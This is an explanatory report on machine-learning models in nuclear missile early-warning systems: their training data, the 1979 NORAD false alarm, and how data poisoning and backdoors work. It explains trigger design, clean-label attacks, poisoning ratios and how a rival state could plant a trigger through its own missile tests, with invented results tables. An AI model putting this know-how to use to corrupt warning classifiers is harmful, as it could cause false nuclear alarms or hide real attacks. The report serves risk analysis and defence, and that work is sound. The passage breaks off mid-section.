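# Data poisoning and backdoors in the training of nuclear early-warning models

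## What is a nuclear early-warning model, and do such models exist yet?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and people that warns a country's leaders of incoming missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first ones during the Cold War, and China is now building its own. These systems are part of what the US military calls nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. An early-warning model is a machine-learning model that helps decide whether sensor data show a missile launch or attack.

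Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, so a person who can alter the examples can alter the behaviour. Security researchers have demonstrated this on many ordinary models. Nobody has publicly documented it on an early-warning model, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether any such model is in service.

A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to cross between continents, and some states keep the option of firing back before the incoming warheads land, a posture known as launch-on-warning. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that this posture can leave leaders only minutes to decide. China may be moving toward the same posture. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Gebara (2026) reported a policy shift there toward launch-on-warning,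 or "early-warning counterstrike". States that plan to act on warning alone depend more heavily on the software that produces the warning.

### From sensor to leader

The first sign of a ballistic missile is the heat of its exhaust, which infrared satellites can detect from orbit during the few minutes its engines burn after launch. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the next generation of US infrared satellites, which will watch the northern hemisphere from highly elliptical orbits and send their data to command centres in near-real time.

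Once the engines cut out, there is much less heat to detect. The warheads, the spent upper stage and any decoys coast through space, and some minutes later they rise above the horizon of a ground radar. The radar sends radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives the position and speed of each object. A computer can then work out where the objects will land. Radar data can also help to tell a warhead from the debris around it. The AN/TPY-2, a transportable US missile-defence radar that Saltini and colleagues use as an example, runs algorithms to do this.

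A good deal of software processes the sensor data before people see it. Infrared satellites detect wildfires, gas flares and sunlight on high cloud as well as missiles, and radars also pick up satellites and orbiting debris. Filtering discards most of these detections. Correlation then matches up what remains, so that a hot spot in the satellite data and a radar track a few minutes later count as one missile rather than two unrelated events. In the US system, according to Saltini and colleagues, software compares each detection with preset thresholds, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic path, and raises an alert when the data exceed them.

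Operators assess the alert, which then goes over secure channels to hubs such as the National Military Command Center. Senior officials there compare it with other sources before deciding whether to take it further. A president or prime minister hears about the alert only after these steps, and receives a short judgement without most of the raw data.

### Two kinds of sensor, two kinds of error

In the United States, an alert normally requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems, according to Saltini and colleagues. These are usually infrared satellites and radar. Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics is called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared detector, but it does not produce the radar echo of an incoming missile.

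A warning system can fail to report a real attack (a missed detection) or report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm). Engineers can trade one error against the other by moving the alert threshold. If they lower it, the system detects fainter launches but also mistakes more wildfires for launches. If they raise it, the system mistakes fewer wildfires for launches but may miss a real missile with an unusual plume.

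Requiring a second sensor to confirm a missile makes false alarms much rarer, but slightly more real missiles are missed. Suppose, for illustration, that the infrared and radar sides each mistake one harmless event in 10,000 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event only once in 100 million harmless events. If each side detects 99 per cent of real missiles, about 98 per cent will be detected by both.

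That multiplication is valid only if the two sides' errors are independent. Otherwise, the chance that both sides are wrong is the chance that the first is wrong times the chance that the second is wrong *given* that the first is. A shared cause of error can raise the second factor toward one, which raises the combined error rate from one in 100 million toward one in 10,000. Two sensors that rely on different physics can still share a cause of error if the same software interprets both, or if engineers built separate software for each from the same flawed data.

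The two-sensor rule also gives less protection against missed detections than against false alarms. If it is applied strictly, a saboteur would have to fool both sensors to cause a false alarm, but could cause a missed detection by suppressing detection by only one. Operators would presumably notice a strong detection from a single sensor regardless of the rule, so the difference is smaller in practice.

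### Where a model would fit, and how someone could corrupt it

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as "launch" and "not a launch". Programmers can write one by hand. For example, they might specify that a source counts as a launch if it is brighter than a certain level, lasts longer than a certain number of seconds and moves in a certain way. An outside reviewer can read a rule like that and dispute it.

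Machine learning instead builds a classifier from examples, without anyone writing down its rule. Engineers collect a training set of examples, usually with the right answer attached to each. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The rule exists only as a large collection of parameters, whose values depend on the examples. This is a problem for nuclear warning, because no one has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack for a model to learn from.

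Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only in the presence of a particular input feature or condition, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor can do well on every ordinary test and still give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. In both cases the attacker finishes the work long beforehand and doesn't need access to the satellite, radar or command centre when the attack takes effect.

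The damage a corrupted model could do would depend on its place in the warning chain. If it filtered data from a single satellite, radar would still provide a separate check, at least in the US system. A corrupted model that classified objects on radar would affect that check instead. A model that combines the satellite and radar data is the most worrying case, because corrupting it could bypass the separation that makes dual phenomenology valuable.

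### What is running today

No government appears to have publicly confirmed using a learned model to help judge whether its live warning data show an attack. Such models are receiving funding, at least in the United States, and are widely discussed.

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, trace automation in this field back to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the late 1950s, a computer network that matched up radar tracks of incoming bombers and cued interceptors. Their study, which the research organisation CNA carried out for the US State Department, includes a table of what the three largest nuclear powers were doing with AI as of 2022. The table lists the United States as using "classic AI" to fuse data from several sensors for tactical warning, meaning warning that an attack is already under way. McDonnell and colleagues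 considered it unclear whether the US had gone beyond classic AI.

Two years later, SIPRI (2024), a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, stated without qualification that missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories and pass them to human operators for validation, citing McDonnell and colleagues. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, repeat the claim almost word for word and cite SIPRI. The three reports therefore amount to one piece of evidence, which dates from 2022 and was more tentative than the later reports. The claim is still plausible because, as Mishra and Reiner point out, planners of nuclear systems have traditionally wanted software whose reasoning they can predict and verify, and hand-written rules meet that requirement.

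The best-known possible exception is Pathfinder, a data-fusion tool at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack on North America. Mishra and Reiner list it among uses of machine learning in NC3. Citing a 2021 news report, they write that Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, whereas the data had previously stayed in separate systems and operators could not see the whole. This is evidence that AI has reached a warning headquarters, but it is weaker evidence of an early-warning model in the sense used here. Merging tracks into one display is a different task from judging that a track is a nuclear missile, and it is unclear from the description whether any learned component makes that judgment.

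On 23 September 2025, the US Space Force unit that runs the infrared missile-warning satellites from Buckley, Colorado, accepted a new data-processing system called FORGE into operations. Space Operations Command says it improves speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. Space Systems Command names a contractor, SciTec, as the developer of the processing software, which shows that private firms write software at the point in the warning chain where a learned model would go. Neither announcement shows that FORGE uses such a model, since well-written conventional code could deliver all of those improvements.

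### What governments are paying for

One contract is strong evidence that the United States is at least trying to build such models. In November 2024 the Air Force hired a small company, Etegent Technologies, to "accelerate" AI and machine learning in preparation for a new missile-warning, tracking and defence architecture that will generate infrared data, according to the contract description reproduced by the procurement tracker G2Xchange. Federal Compass' *Air Force Award* reports that the contract has a ceiling of $1.7 million, with about $1 million already committed, and drew a single bid.

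This is inexpensive development work. For comparison, the ground system for one of the new satellite constellations costs up to $446.8 million, more than 250 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Kratos scores $447M Space Force award for missile tracking ground system* (2026). The small sum is a poor guide to how important the resulting model might become, because software can be a minor part of a budget and still determine which detections an operator sees.

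Other purchases suggest the same, though the public information about them doesn't mention machine learning. Reim's *LM To Prototype New Algorithms For OPIR Missile Tracking Satellites* reports a $5.2 million contract for Lockheed Martin to prototype algorithms that tell types of missile apart in infrared satellite data. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* (2025) reports that the US Missile Defense Agency is looking for better classification software, including for its upgraded early warning radars. Machine learning is good at sorting objects into classes from noisy signals, so it would be surprising if no bidder proposed it. This is a guess about the bidders, and it doesn't establish that the programmes use machine learning.

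The radar purchase also shows how a learned model might end up in nuclear warning systems without anyone deciding to put it there. Many of the systems involved serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, or both conventional and nuclear missions. An agency could buy a classifier to help interceptors pick out a warhead, and its output could then also go to the people who tell the president about incoming missiles.

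### What officials say

US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, has become much more open about wanting AI. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, as Mishra and Reiner observe. By March 2025, the command's annual statement to Congress had a section on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and General Anthony Cotton, its commander at the time, called AI central to modernising the system. In the same statement, the command promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. It also describes opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", so it has presumably not finished adopting the technology.

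Cotton's successor, Correll, has taken the same position. Exchange Monitor reports that he listed integrating AI alongside modernising NC3. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander*, he suggests that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, and concedes that in fielding new technology the United States is "not where we need to be yet". His example concerns intelligence analysis, the gradual work of noticing that an adversary may be preparing something. Military writers call this strategic warning, and it uses quite different data from launch detection, which relies on a missile's infrared flash. Statements about AI and "warning" often fail to distinguish between the two.

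Informed outsiders disagree about whether nuclear states are integrating AI into NC3. Shanahan found "no evidence" in September 2025 that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into NC3, although he considers its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration was already under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had begun working with US nuclear weapons laboratories. But a language model that helps cleared researchers in a laboratory is poor evidence about the software in a satellite ground station. Shanahan's position is better supported for formal NC3, but it depends heavily on the word "directly", and he himself says that the boundary of NC3 is porous.

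### Russia, China and India

The most specific claim about Russia comes from McDonnell and colleagues, who judged it "very likely" (a probability of 80 to 95 per cent) that Russia was upgrading the radar stations of its missile-attack warning system with AI to measure and assess incoming threats. They were even more confident that Russia's National Defense Management Center already used AI-enabled modelling for strategic warning. SIPRI also mentions a report of an AI control capability in development for the S-500 air-defence system. None of these sources establishes what kind of AI is involved, and McDonnell and colleagues suspect that many Russian decision-support systems are fairly simple.

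The same 2023 study gave only a roughly even chance that China was pursuing AI for early warning and attack assessment. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, goes further and includes radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that use AI for decision-making and situational awareness. She says that much of her survey rests on technical, media and industry reports, since China publishes little about its nuclear command arrangements. "Early-warning platform" is also a loose term that can include aircraft that look for other aircraft. Her findings make Chinese interest more likely than it looked in 2023, but they don't show that China's missile-warning chain contains a learned model.

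India has planned a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites and looked into improving radar with deep learning, a many-layered form of machine learning. SIPRI cites both as signs of interest. However, a surveillance satellite that photographs the ground is not a launch detector. Saalman also found that official Indian sources on nuclear systems mostly discuss civil power plants or theoretical applications.

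### What secrecy hides

All of this comes from budgets, speeches, procurement notices and analysts' inferences from them. SIPRI describes public information on plans to combine AI with nuclear systems as severely limited. A state that had a learned model in its warning chain, or had tried one and given up, would have good reasons to keep it secret. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only modest evidence that no such models exist, particularly in countries that publish less than the United States.

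Outsiders also cannot see whether a model advises operators or discards data before operators see them, whether both sensors in a pair use software from the same supplier, or what data the model was trained on. The risk depends on these details. The Missile Defense Agency gives one small clue about training data in a request to industry listed on the tender site BidNet Direct. It asks firms to describe their classification algorithms for ballistic missile defence and to state whether the data they have worked with were simulated or measured.

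## Where would the training data come from?

The Missile Defense Agency asked companies whether their data were simulated or measured. An early-warning model would probably use both kinds. Satellites and radars have recorded thousands of real rockets, but engineers would have to simulate the data for a mass nuclear attack. Outsiders can't inspect an actual training set, but they can work out which kinds of data exist and what each kind leaves out.

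### Real launches

Space launches are probably the largest source. Countries and companies now send more than 200 rockets a year towards orbit, and US infrared satellites have watched for launches since the early 1970s. In its first minutes, a space rocket looks much like a long-range missile to these satellites, and several families of space rocket began as missiles. The labels are easy to check because operators usually announce their flights and other people can track what reaches orbit, so anyone who relabelled a space launch as a missile would contradict a public record. NORAD has long kept its own record too. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes a NORAD computer centre that followed each satellite from launch until its orbit decayed.

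Missile tests are closer to a real attack, and several countries hold them every year. The missiles are mostly launched from a small number of ranges, one or a few at a time, and often after a public warning to ships and aircraft. A model trained on these tests could learn patterns specific to test ranges instead of the features of missiles.

Test launches also give a model no examples of an attack. GAO reports that on 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. One appeared to be on a path that could end in the United States, and NORAD called a conference of senior officers to assess the threat. The right label for that launch is "not an attack", as it is for every other long-range missile launch on record. A model trained only on real launches to separate attacks from non-attacks could therefore get a perfect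 score by calling every launch harmless.

The only real salvos come from wars. Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles in 1991, and Russia has fired ballistic missiles at Ukraine since 2022. Iran fired well over 100 at Israel on each of two nights in 2024, and hundreds more in June 2025. Satellite recordings of these attacks would show many plumes at once, from missiles launched by crews who were trying to do damage. Labelling the recordings takes more work, since analysts have to match each plume to a missile type using wreckage, impact sites and the attacker's claims. The missiles also have shorter ranges than intercontinental ones, so they burn for less time and fly lower. The large radars that guard North America mostly look north and out to sea, so their archives probably contain much less data from these wars than the satellite archives do.

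False alarms are useful training data too, because a model has to learn what to ignore. In October 1979 a radar on the US west coast picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch and impact. Fires and sunlit clouds are common in the infrared record, but cases like this one are rare.

### Scripted attacks

Military exercises include simulated mass attacks. Staff write a script, and software feeds the resulting warnings into command-centre equipment so that crews can practise or engineers can test the system. US forces were doing this in the 1970s, so exercises may have produced a lot of data, but it is unclear how much anyone has kept. Some of it would make poor training data for a sensor model, because a script can enter the warning chain late, as finished messages with no satellite images or radar echoes behind them. A model could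 learn from these messages how an attack appears on an operator's screen, but not how it appears in satellite data. Missile-defence flight tests are also scripted, but they use real rockets.

Synthetic data can fill this gap. It comes from a simulator, which is software that uses physics to compute what a sensor would record in a given event. Government laboratories and their contractors would probably write the simulator. They could simulate as many attacks as their computing time allowed, and label each one automatically because they would already know what they had simulated.

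However, a simulated attack contains only what its makers knew or guessed. If a rival has a decoy that intelligence agencies have never seen, no simulated attack will include it. The makers also must guess how an enemy would time its launches and whether it would try to blind the satellites first. Exercise scripts rest on the same guesses, so the two sources may agree and both be wrong.

### Data that contractors prepare

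Contractors would mostly supply the same recordings and simulations, after collecting, cleaning and labelling them. This work already has a large market in satellite imagery. SIPRI reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency plans a five-year data-labelling programme, and cites a news article that values it at $700 million. The French company Preligens, which specialises in identifying military equipment in satellite pictures, sells software to France's defence ministry and NATO. Neither example involves launch detection, where secrecy would probably mean fewer suppliers.

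Even on a secret project, responsibility can be spread across many organizations. GAO counted eight contractors and four Air Force contracting offices, only one of them at NORAD, on the computer system that NORAD was building in the 1970s, and blamed this fragmented management for part of the delay. If a training set were built in a similar way, it would be hard to establish who had changed what, and each company's network would give intruders another way in.

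### The argument from scarcity

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, Saltini argues that real-world data are so scarce that any early-warning model would have to rely on a data set "built largely on synthetic data". She adds that imperfect data would make the model less reliable and easier to attack.

Others share her premise without drawing the same conclusion. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's policies on autonomous weapons, asked in a public debate, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reports his answer, which was that thankfully there isn't one. He expected AI to fail in a nuclear crisis because it copes badly with situations outside its training data. Vladislav Chernavskikh, who wrote the SIPRI paper, says that there are few real examples of nuclear crises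 or nuclear use, and that this makes errors more likely when AI advises commanders. He is not discussing launch detection there.

Scarce data matters even to someone who has an excellent simulator. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people can recognise a bad output only if they can compare it with ground truth, meaning a reliable record of what really happened. Engineers can check a launch detector against recent launches, but they can't check an attack detector the same way because they have no record of a nuclear attack.

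### How short is the supply?

The shortage depends on what the model has to judge.

| Judgement | Real examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is this heat source a rocket? | Thousands of launches, and many more fires, flares and reflections | Missiles that no one has flown within view of the sensor |
| Where will it come down? | Many tracked flights, plus the laws of motion | Long-range missiles aimed at the defended country |
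| Is this object a warhead or a decoy? | Some flight tests, best documented for a country's own missiles | Most of a rival's decoys |
| Is a mass nuclear attack under way? | None, though regional wars offer smaller salvos | Nearly everything |

Saltini's claim is therefore too strong for the first judgement but sound for the last. The same distinction explains part of the disagreement in Scharre's debate with Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official. Mineiro wanted AI for tasks such as classifying objects and determining flight paths, for which real examples exist. Scharre was talking about nuclear war, for which there are no real examples.

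The difference also affects how much a test can prove. Suppose a model detects every one of *n* real launches, and that future launches will resemble them. A standard statistical rule then gives about 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 3/*n* of such launches. With 3,000 launches, the limit is one miss in 1,000. For mass attacks *n* is zero, so the rule sets no limit. Saltini opens her commentary with a fictional war in 2029, in which a model with a perfect record on test launches reports a barrage of Chinese submarine missiles that doesn't exist. People in the story trust the model because of its record, even though success on single launches is very weak evidence about barrages.

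Engineers can reduce the shortage by giving the model a narrower task. A mass attack consists of many single launches, so a learned model could detect each one, ordinary code could count them, and people could judge what the count meant. That design would need far fewer invented attacks than a model that takes in all the data and outputs "attack". It would still need some, because hundreds of simultaneous plumes might overlap or overload a sensor in ways that no recording shows.

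*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) suggests another remedy, using several algorithms trained on different data sets. This should help with single launches, because separate sensors have recorded separate events. It would help less with mass attacks if the data sets came from the same intelligence estimates.

Experts do not always apply the scarcity argument to early warning. In February 2025, 30 specialists at a workshop concluded that AI is riskiest where the stakes are high and ground-truth data are scarce. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), its account of the workshop, lists early warning among the low-stakes uses. The participants seem to have been thinking of rule-based software that merges data streams. A model trained to detect whether an attack was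 under way would meet both conditions for high risk.

### From scenario to trained model

No state has published its process for building such a model. Ordinary machine-learning practice suggests roughly the following steps, and someone could change the data at each of them.

1. Analysts write attack scenarios, using intelligence estimates of a rival's missiles and plans. A false estimate, or a kind of attack that someone leaves out, would affect every example that follows from it.
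2. A simulator turns the scenarios into sensor data. One change to its code or settings could alter thousands of examples at once.
3. Satellites and radars record real events, and ground stations process and store the recordings. An insider or intruder could alter, delete or add files. A rival state also has some influence here without breaking into anything, because its own missile tests are part of what the sensors record.
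4. People or software label the recordings. Someone could change a label and leave the recording untouched.
5. Engineers merge the real and synthetic data, discard what looks faulty, and set some aside for testing. Whoever controls this step influences both what the model learns and how others will judge it.
6. Engineers train the model. They may start from one that another organisation has already trained, in which case theirs could inherit a flaw from data they have never seen.
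7. After the model enters service, engineers retrain it on new recordings, which opens the earlier steps again.

The steps differ in how far a change would spread and how easily anyone could notice it. A false label on a space launch affects one example and contradicts public records. A change to a scenario or simulator could affect every example of a mass attack, and no real recordings of a mass attack exist to reveal the error.

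### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

In 1979, simulated attack data got into NORAD's live warning system. NORAD was developing a new computer system, 427M, and testing software on the same computers that processed live warnings. GAO found that on 9 November someone inadvertently fed in data from a test scenario, and the screens showed a mass missile raid. Ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

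According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, software simulating a Soviet attack was running as a test of the 427M computers, and the simulated attack "inexplicably" passed into the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion.

Officers discovered the error quickly because the raid appeared only in NORAD's computers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memo that Odom passed up through the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected no such attack. Staff at other command centres received some sensor data directly and noticed the mismatch within a minute. Officials judged the warning false in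 less than six minutes.

Lin uses the incident as a warning about AI. He argues that a system built to combine all early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the incident for a real attack, since a realistic tape would include all the sensor data an attack would produce. Brown's account makes this less certain. The real satellites and radars contradicted the display throughout, so a model with direct access to them would have received conflicting evidence, while a model that received only what NORAD's computers passed on would not.

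Brown told Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination. Less than four months later, test data was reported as real twice more, by other routes. *NORAD False Events* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. The next day a wrongly set switch at a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real. Staff recognised both errors at once, partly because they knew tests were under way.

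NORAD had asked for an isolated test computer before the incident, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. Afterwards it got a $16 million test facility separate from the live system, and GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not happen again. The builders of an early-warning model could not fully copy this remedy, because they would be mixing simulated and real data on purpose. The NORAD crew could not immediately tell the two apart from the display alone, so the builders would depend on an accurate record of which examples were simulated.

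The incident is much weaker evidence about poisoning, because GAO treated it as an accident and no model was trained on the data. After four months of work, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). This shows how hard it can be to trace bad data to their source, even in conventional software, but it isn't a sign of sabotage.

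In 1979 the false data set off an alarm within seconds, and working sensors contradicted it. A false training example would set off no alarm when it arrived and might sit in an archive for years before anyone used it. The simulated target of 5 March 1980 could have become such an example by accident if NORAD had stored it as a real detection and nobody had corrected the entry.

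## How do data poisoning and backdoors work?

A false entry in an archive can do harm only once engineers train a model on it. The amount of harm then depends on how much weight the training procedure gives to one example among thousands.

### Training and average error

During training, the model guesses an answer for each example, and a formula called the loss function scores the guess against the label. A low loss means a close match. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, describes training as adjusting a model to minimise this loss. With *n* examples, the quantity to minimise is usually the average:

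*E* = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / *n*

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the first example, ℓ₂ the loss on the second, and so on. At each step the procedure makes small changes to the parameters that lower *E*. It treats every label as true, so when a label is false, lowering the loss moves the model towards the false answer.

A few false labels often influence training even when the loss is averaged over many correct ones. Many classifiers output a probability for each answer, and a common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled answer. This loss is about 0.01 if the model gives that answer 99 per cent, and about 4.6 if it gives 1 per cent. One example that contradicts the model this strongly therefore adds as much to the total as about 460 that agree with it, so training can reduce the total a lot by fitting that example.

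Training examples also mainly affect how a model classifies similar inputs, so altering a small share of the training set can be enough if it includes most of the examples of one type. Suppose a training set has 10,000 recordings, and 20 of them show an unusual type of missile. Someone relabels 15 of those 20 as "not a launch", which alters 0.15 per cent of the set. If the model can recognise the type but can't tell the 20 recordings apart, its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the labels within the group. It will therefore give a 75 per cent probability that such a missile is not a launch. The other 9,980 recordings have little influence on that answer because they show other things. Real models won't match these proportions so neatly, because they use the same parameters for every type of missile.

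### Poisoning without a trigger

An attacker who only wants to make a model useless can lower its accuracy on everything, for example by giving random training examples false labels. NIST calls this availability poisoning. The attacker may have to poison a large share of the data, and the model's owners can usually detect the attack because the model's accuracy falls on standard tests. The earliest poisoning attacks were of this type. In one from 2008, researchers filled spam emails with words from legitimate ones, so that a filter trained on them would block legitimate mail. An early-warning model poisoned this way would probably fail its tests and never enter service, which would waste its owners' time and money but wouldn't cause a false warning.

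Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on only a few chosen inputs. Subpopulation poisoning is broader and affects every input that shares certain features, as with the unusual missile above. It requires altered examples in proportion to the size of the group, so a rare group requires few. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a hypothetical drone-image model that learns from pictures of enemy vehicles labelled as civilian trucks and then under-reports threats.

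A state that wanted a rival's model to fail to detect one of its own missiles might prefer this method, because the missile itself would cause the error without a separate trigger. But anyone who tested the model on correctly labelled recordings of that missile would see it fail. The attack is least likely to be discovered when such recordings are scarce or when the attacker has also corrupted the test set.

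Poisoning has happened outside laboratories. NIST's three examples are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. People submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, and the service began to misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders could send them, whereas far fewer people could add to the recordings used to retrain an early-warning model.

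NIST also describes research on models that detect cyberattacks against industrial plants. Owners often retrain these models on data from normal operation. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor while that data is collected, and the retrained model will then treat a real attack as normal. This case is closer to missile warning, where a rival's own missile tests end up in the training data.

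### Backdoors and the two losses

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the backdoored neural network. They were concerned about customers who pay another company to train a model or who start from a model somebody else has trained. They planted backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier and then in a US traffic-sign classifier. According to NIST's summary, they added a small patch to some of the training images and changed those images' labels to the attacker's preferred class, so the model learned to associate the patch with that class.

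The average error now has two parts. Let *r* be the poisoning ratio, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. Then:

*E* = (1 − *r*) × *E*(clean) + *r* × *E*(triggered)

*E*(clean) is the average loss over ordinary examples with their correct labels. *E*(triggered) is the average loss over examples that contain the trigger and have the attacker's label. The engineers see only the total and think of it as the loss on one task. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes the backdoor as a secondary task that the model learns in addition to its primary one.

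A model can do well on both parts because they concern different inputs. In the missile example, near-identical recordings had opposite labels, so the model had to compromise. A backdoor creates no such conflict because the trigger marks which recordings get a different answer, and a model with enough parameters can learn both answers.

A very simple model makes this exact. Suppose it decides by computing a score:

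score = *g*(*x*) + *v* × *z*

Here *g*(*x*) is the model's ordinary judgement of the recording *x*, *z* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and *v* is a parameter. In every clean example *z* is 0, so changing *v* does not affect *E*(clean). Training can raise *v* until the trigger outweighs everything else, and no amount of clean data will lower it. Models also tend to learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, according to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026). This is probably because the trigger predicts the label every time, whereas real objects vary.

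Real triggers are rarely this cleanly separated from the data. Sensor noise can resemble a faint trigger, so a model that reacts to the trigger will also make some mistakes on clean inputs. For a simple classifier of noisy data, Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong the trigger must be for a given number of poisoned examples. If the classifier can only adjust the weights on the features it is given, an attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong. If it can also learn a new feature that responds to the trigger, as modern networks can, the same reduction requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

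In both cases, when the poisoning ratio *r* is small, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to *r*² or smaller, so cutting *r* tenfold makes the change about a hundred times smaller. The exact results hold for a model with a single artificial neuron and bell-curve noise. Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on three standard sets of small images, and those that learned their own features again needed weaker triggers.

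### False labels and correct labels

In the original form of the attack, the poisoned examples have false labels. A reviewer could spot a picture of one digit labeled as another if it was among the pictures they checked.

An attacker can avoid this risk by leaving the labels correct and altering only the content, which researchers call a clean-label attack. To create a backdoor this way, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that really belong to the class they want the model to predict. If a certain mark appears in many harmless events that are correctly labelled as harmless, a model may learn to associate the mark with that label. But it may instead learn to classify the events from their other features and make little use of the mark. This helps explain why, according to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

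In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons training data without changing its labels. NIST considers these attacks more realistic than ones that change labels, because attackers often can't do that. For example, someone who writes malicious software can submit files to a shared database, but antivirus programs will label them. A state that tests missiles in view of a rival's satellites is in a similar position, since the rival's analysts supply the labels. Nobody has shown publicly that a state could plant a backdoor this way.

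Besides influencing the training data, an attacker using a backdoor has to get the trigger into the working model's input. A state might do this with its own missiles. A hacker or terrorist group trying to cause a false alarm would find it much harder, unless it could also break into the live data.

### Three measures

Researchers usually describe a backdoor with three numbers: the poisoning ratio; clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger; and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. The results below are invented and show four versions of a classifier, each trained on 10,000 recordings.

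| Training data | Poisoning ratio | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 97.0% | 1% |
| 2,000 random false labels | 20% | 89.0% | No trigger |
| 5 triggered examples | 0.05% | 97.0% | 4% |
| 100 triggered examples | 1% | 96.9% | 98% |

The random false labels reduce accuracy by eight points, which a tester would notice. The successful backdoor reduces it by only 0.1 points, or one recording in a test of 1,000. Retraining the unaltered model could easily change its accuracy by as much. Engineers who tested only on clean recordings would have no reason to prefer the unaltered model to the backdoored one.

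The invented numbers are similar to published ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in several simple classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing pictures. Attack success ranged from about 97 to 100 per cent. On the clothing pictures, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, in a model with 20 per cent of its training data poisoned. On the digits, no model's clean accuracy changed by more than about 1.2 points.

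The first row shows 1 per cent because an unaltered model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) excludes such errors by counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added. Published rates are therefore not always comparable.

These measures can also mislead when one class is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 recordings show a simulated mass attack. A model that missed all 100 could still be 99.9 per cent accurate, so testers need separate figures for missed detections and false alarms. If someone altered 50 of the 100, the poisoning ratio would be 0.05 per cent, yet half of the model's examples of attacks would be corrupted. *RPP* (2026) reports preliminary results in which poisoning 0.3 per cent of a very unbalanced data set gave an attack success rate above 95 per cent.

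A backdoor with a very high success rate may still fail to hide a missile attack. If a model classified 200 missiles separately and a backdoor made it miss 98 per cent of them, it would still detect about four. An attacker who wanted to cause a false alarm might need the trigger to work only once.

### The 250-document result

Most studies of backdoors have used poisoning ratios of 5 per cent or less, as *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) observes, because they assume the attacker is an outsider who can influence only a little of the data. A dishonest company that trained the model itself could poison as much of the data as it liked. Researchers usually assumed that outsiders would need proportionally more poison for a larger training set, which would have made the largest models the safest.

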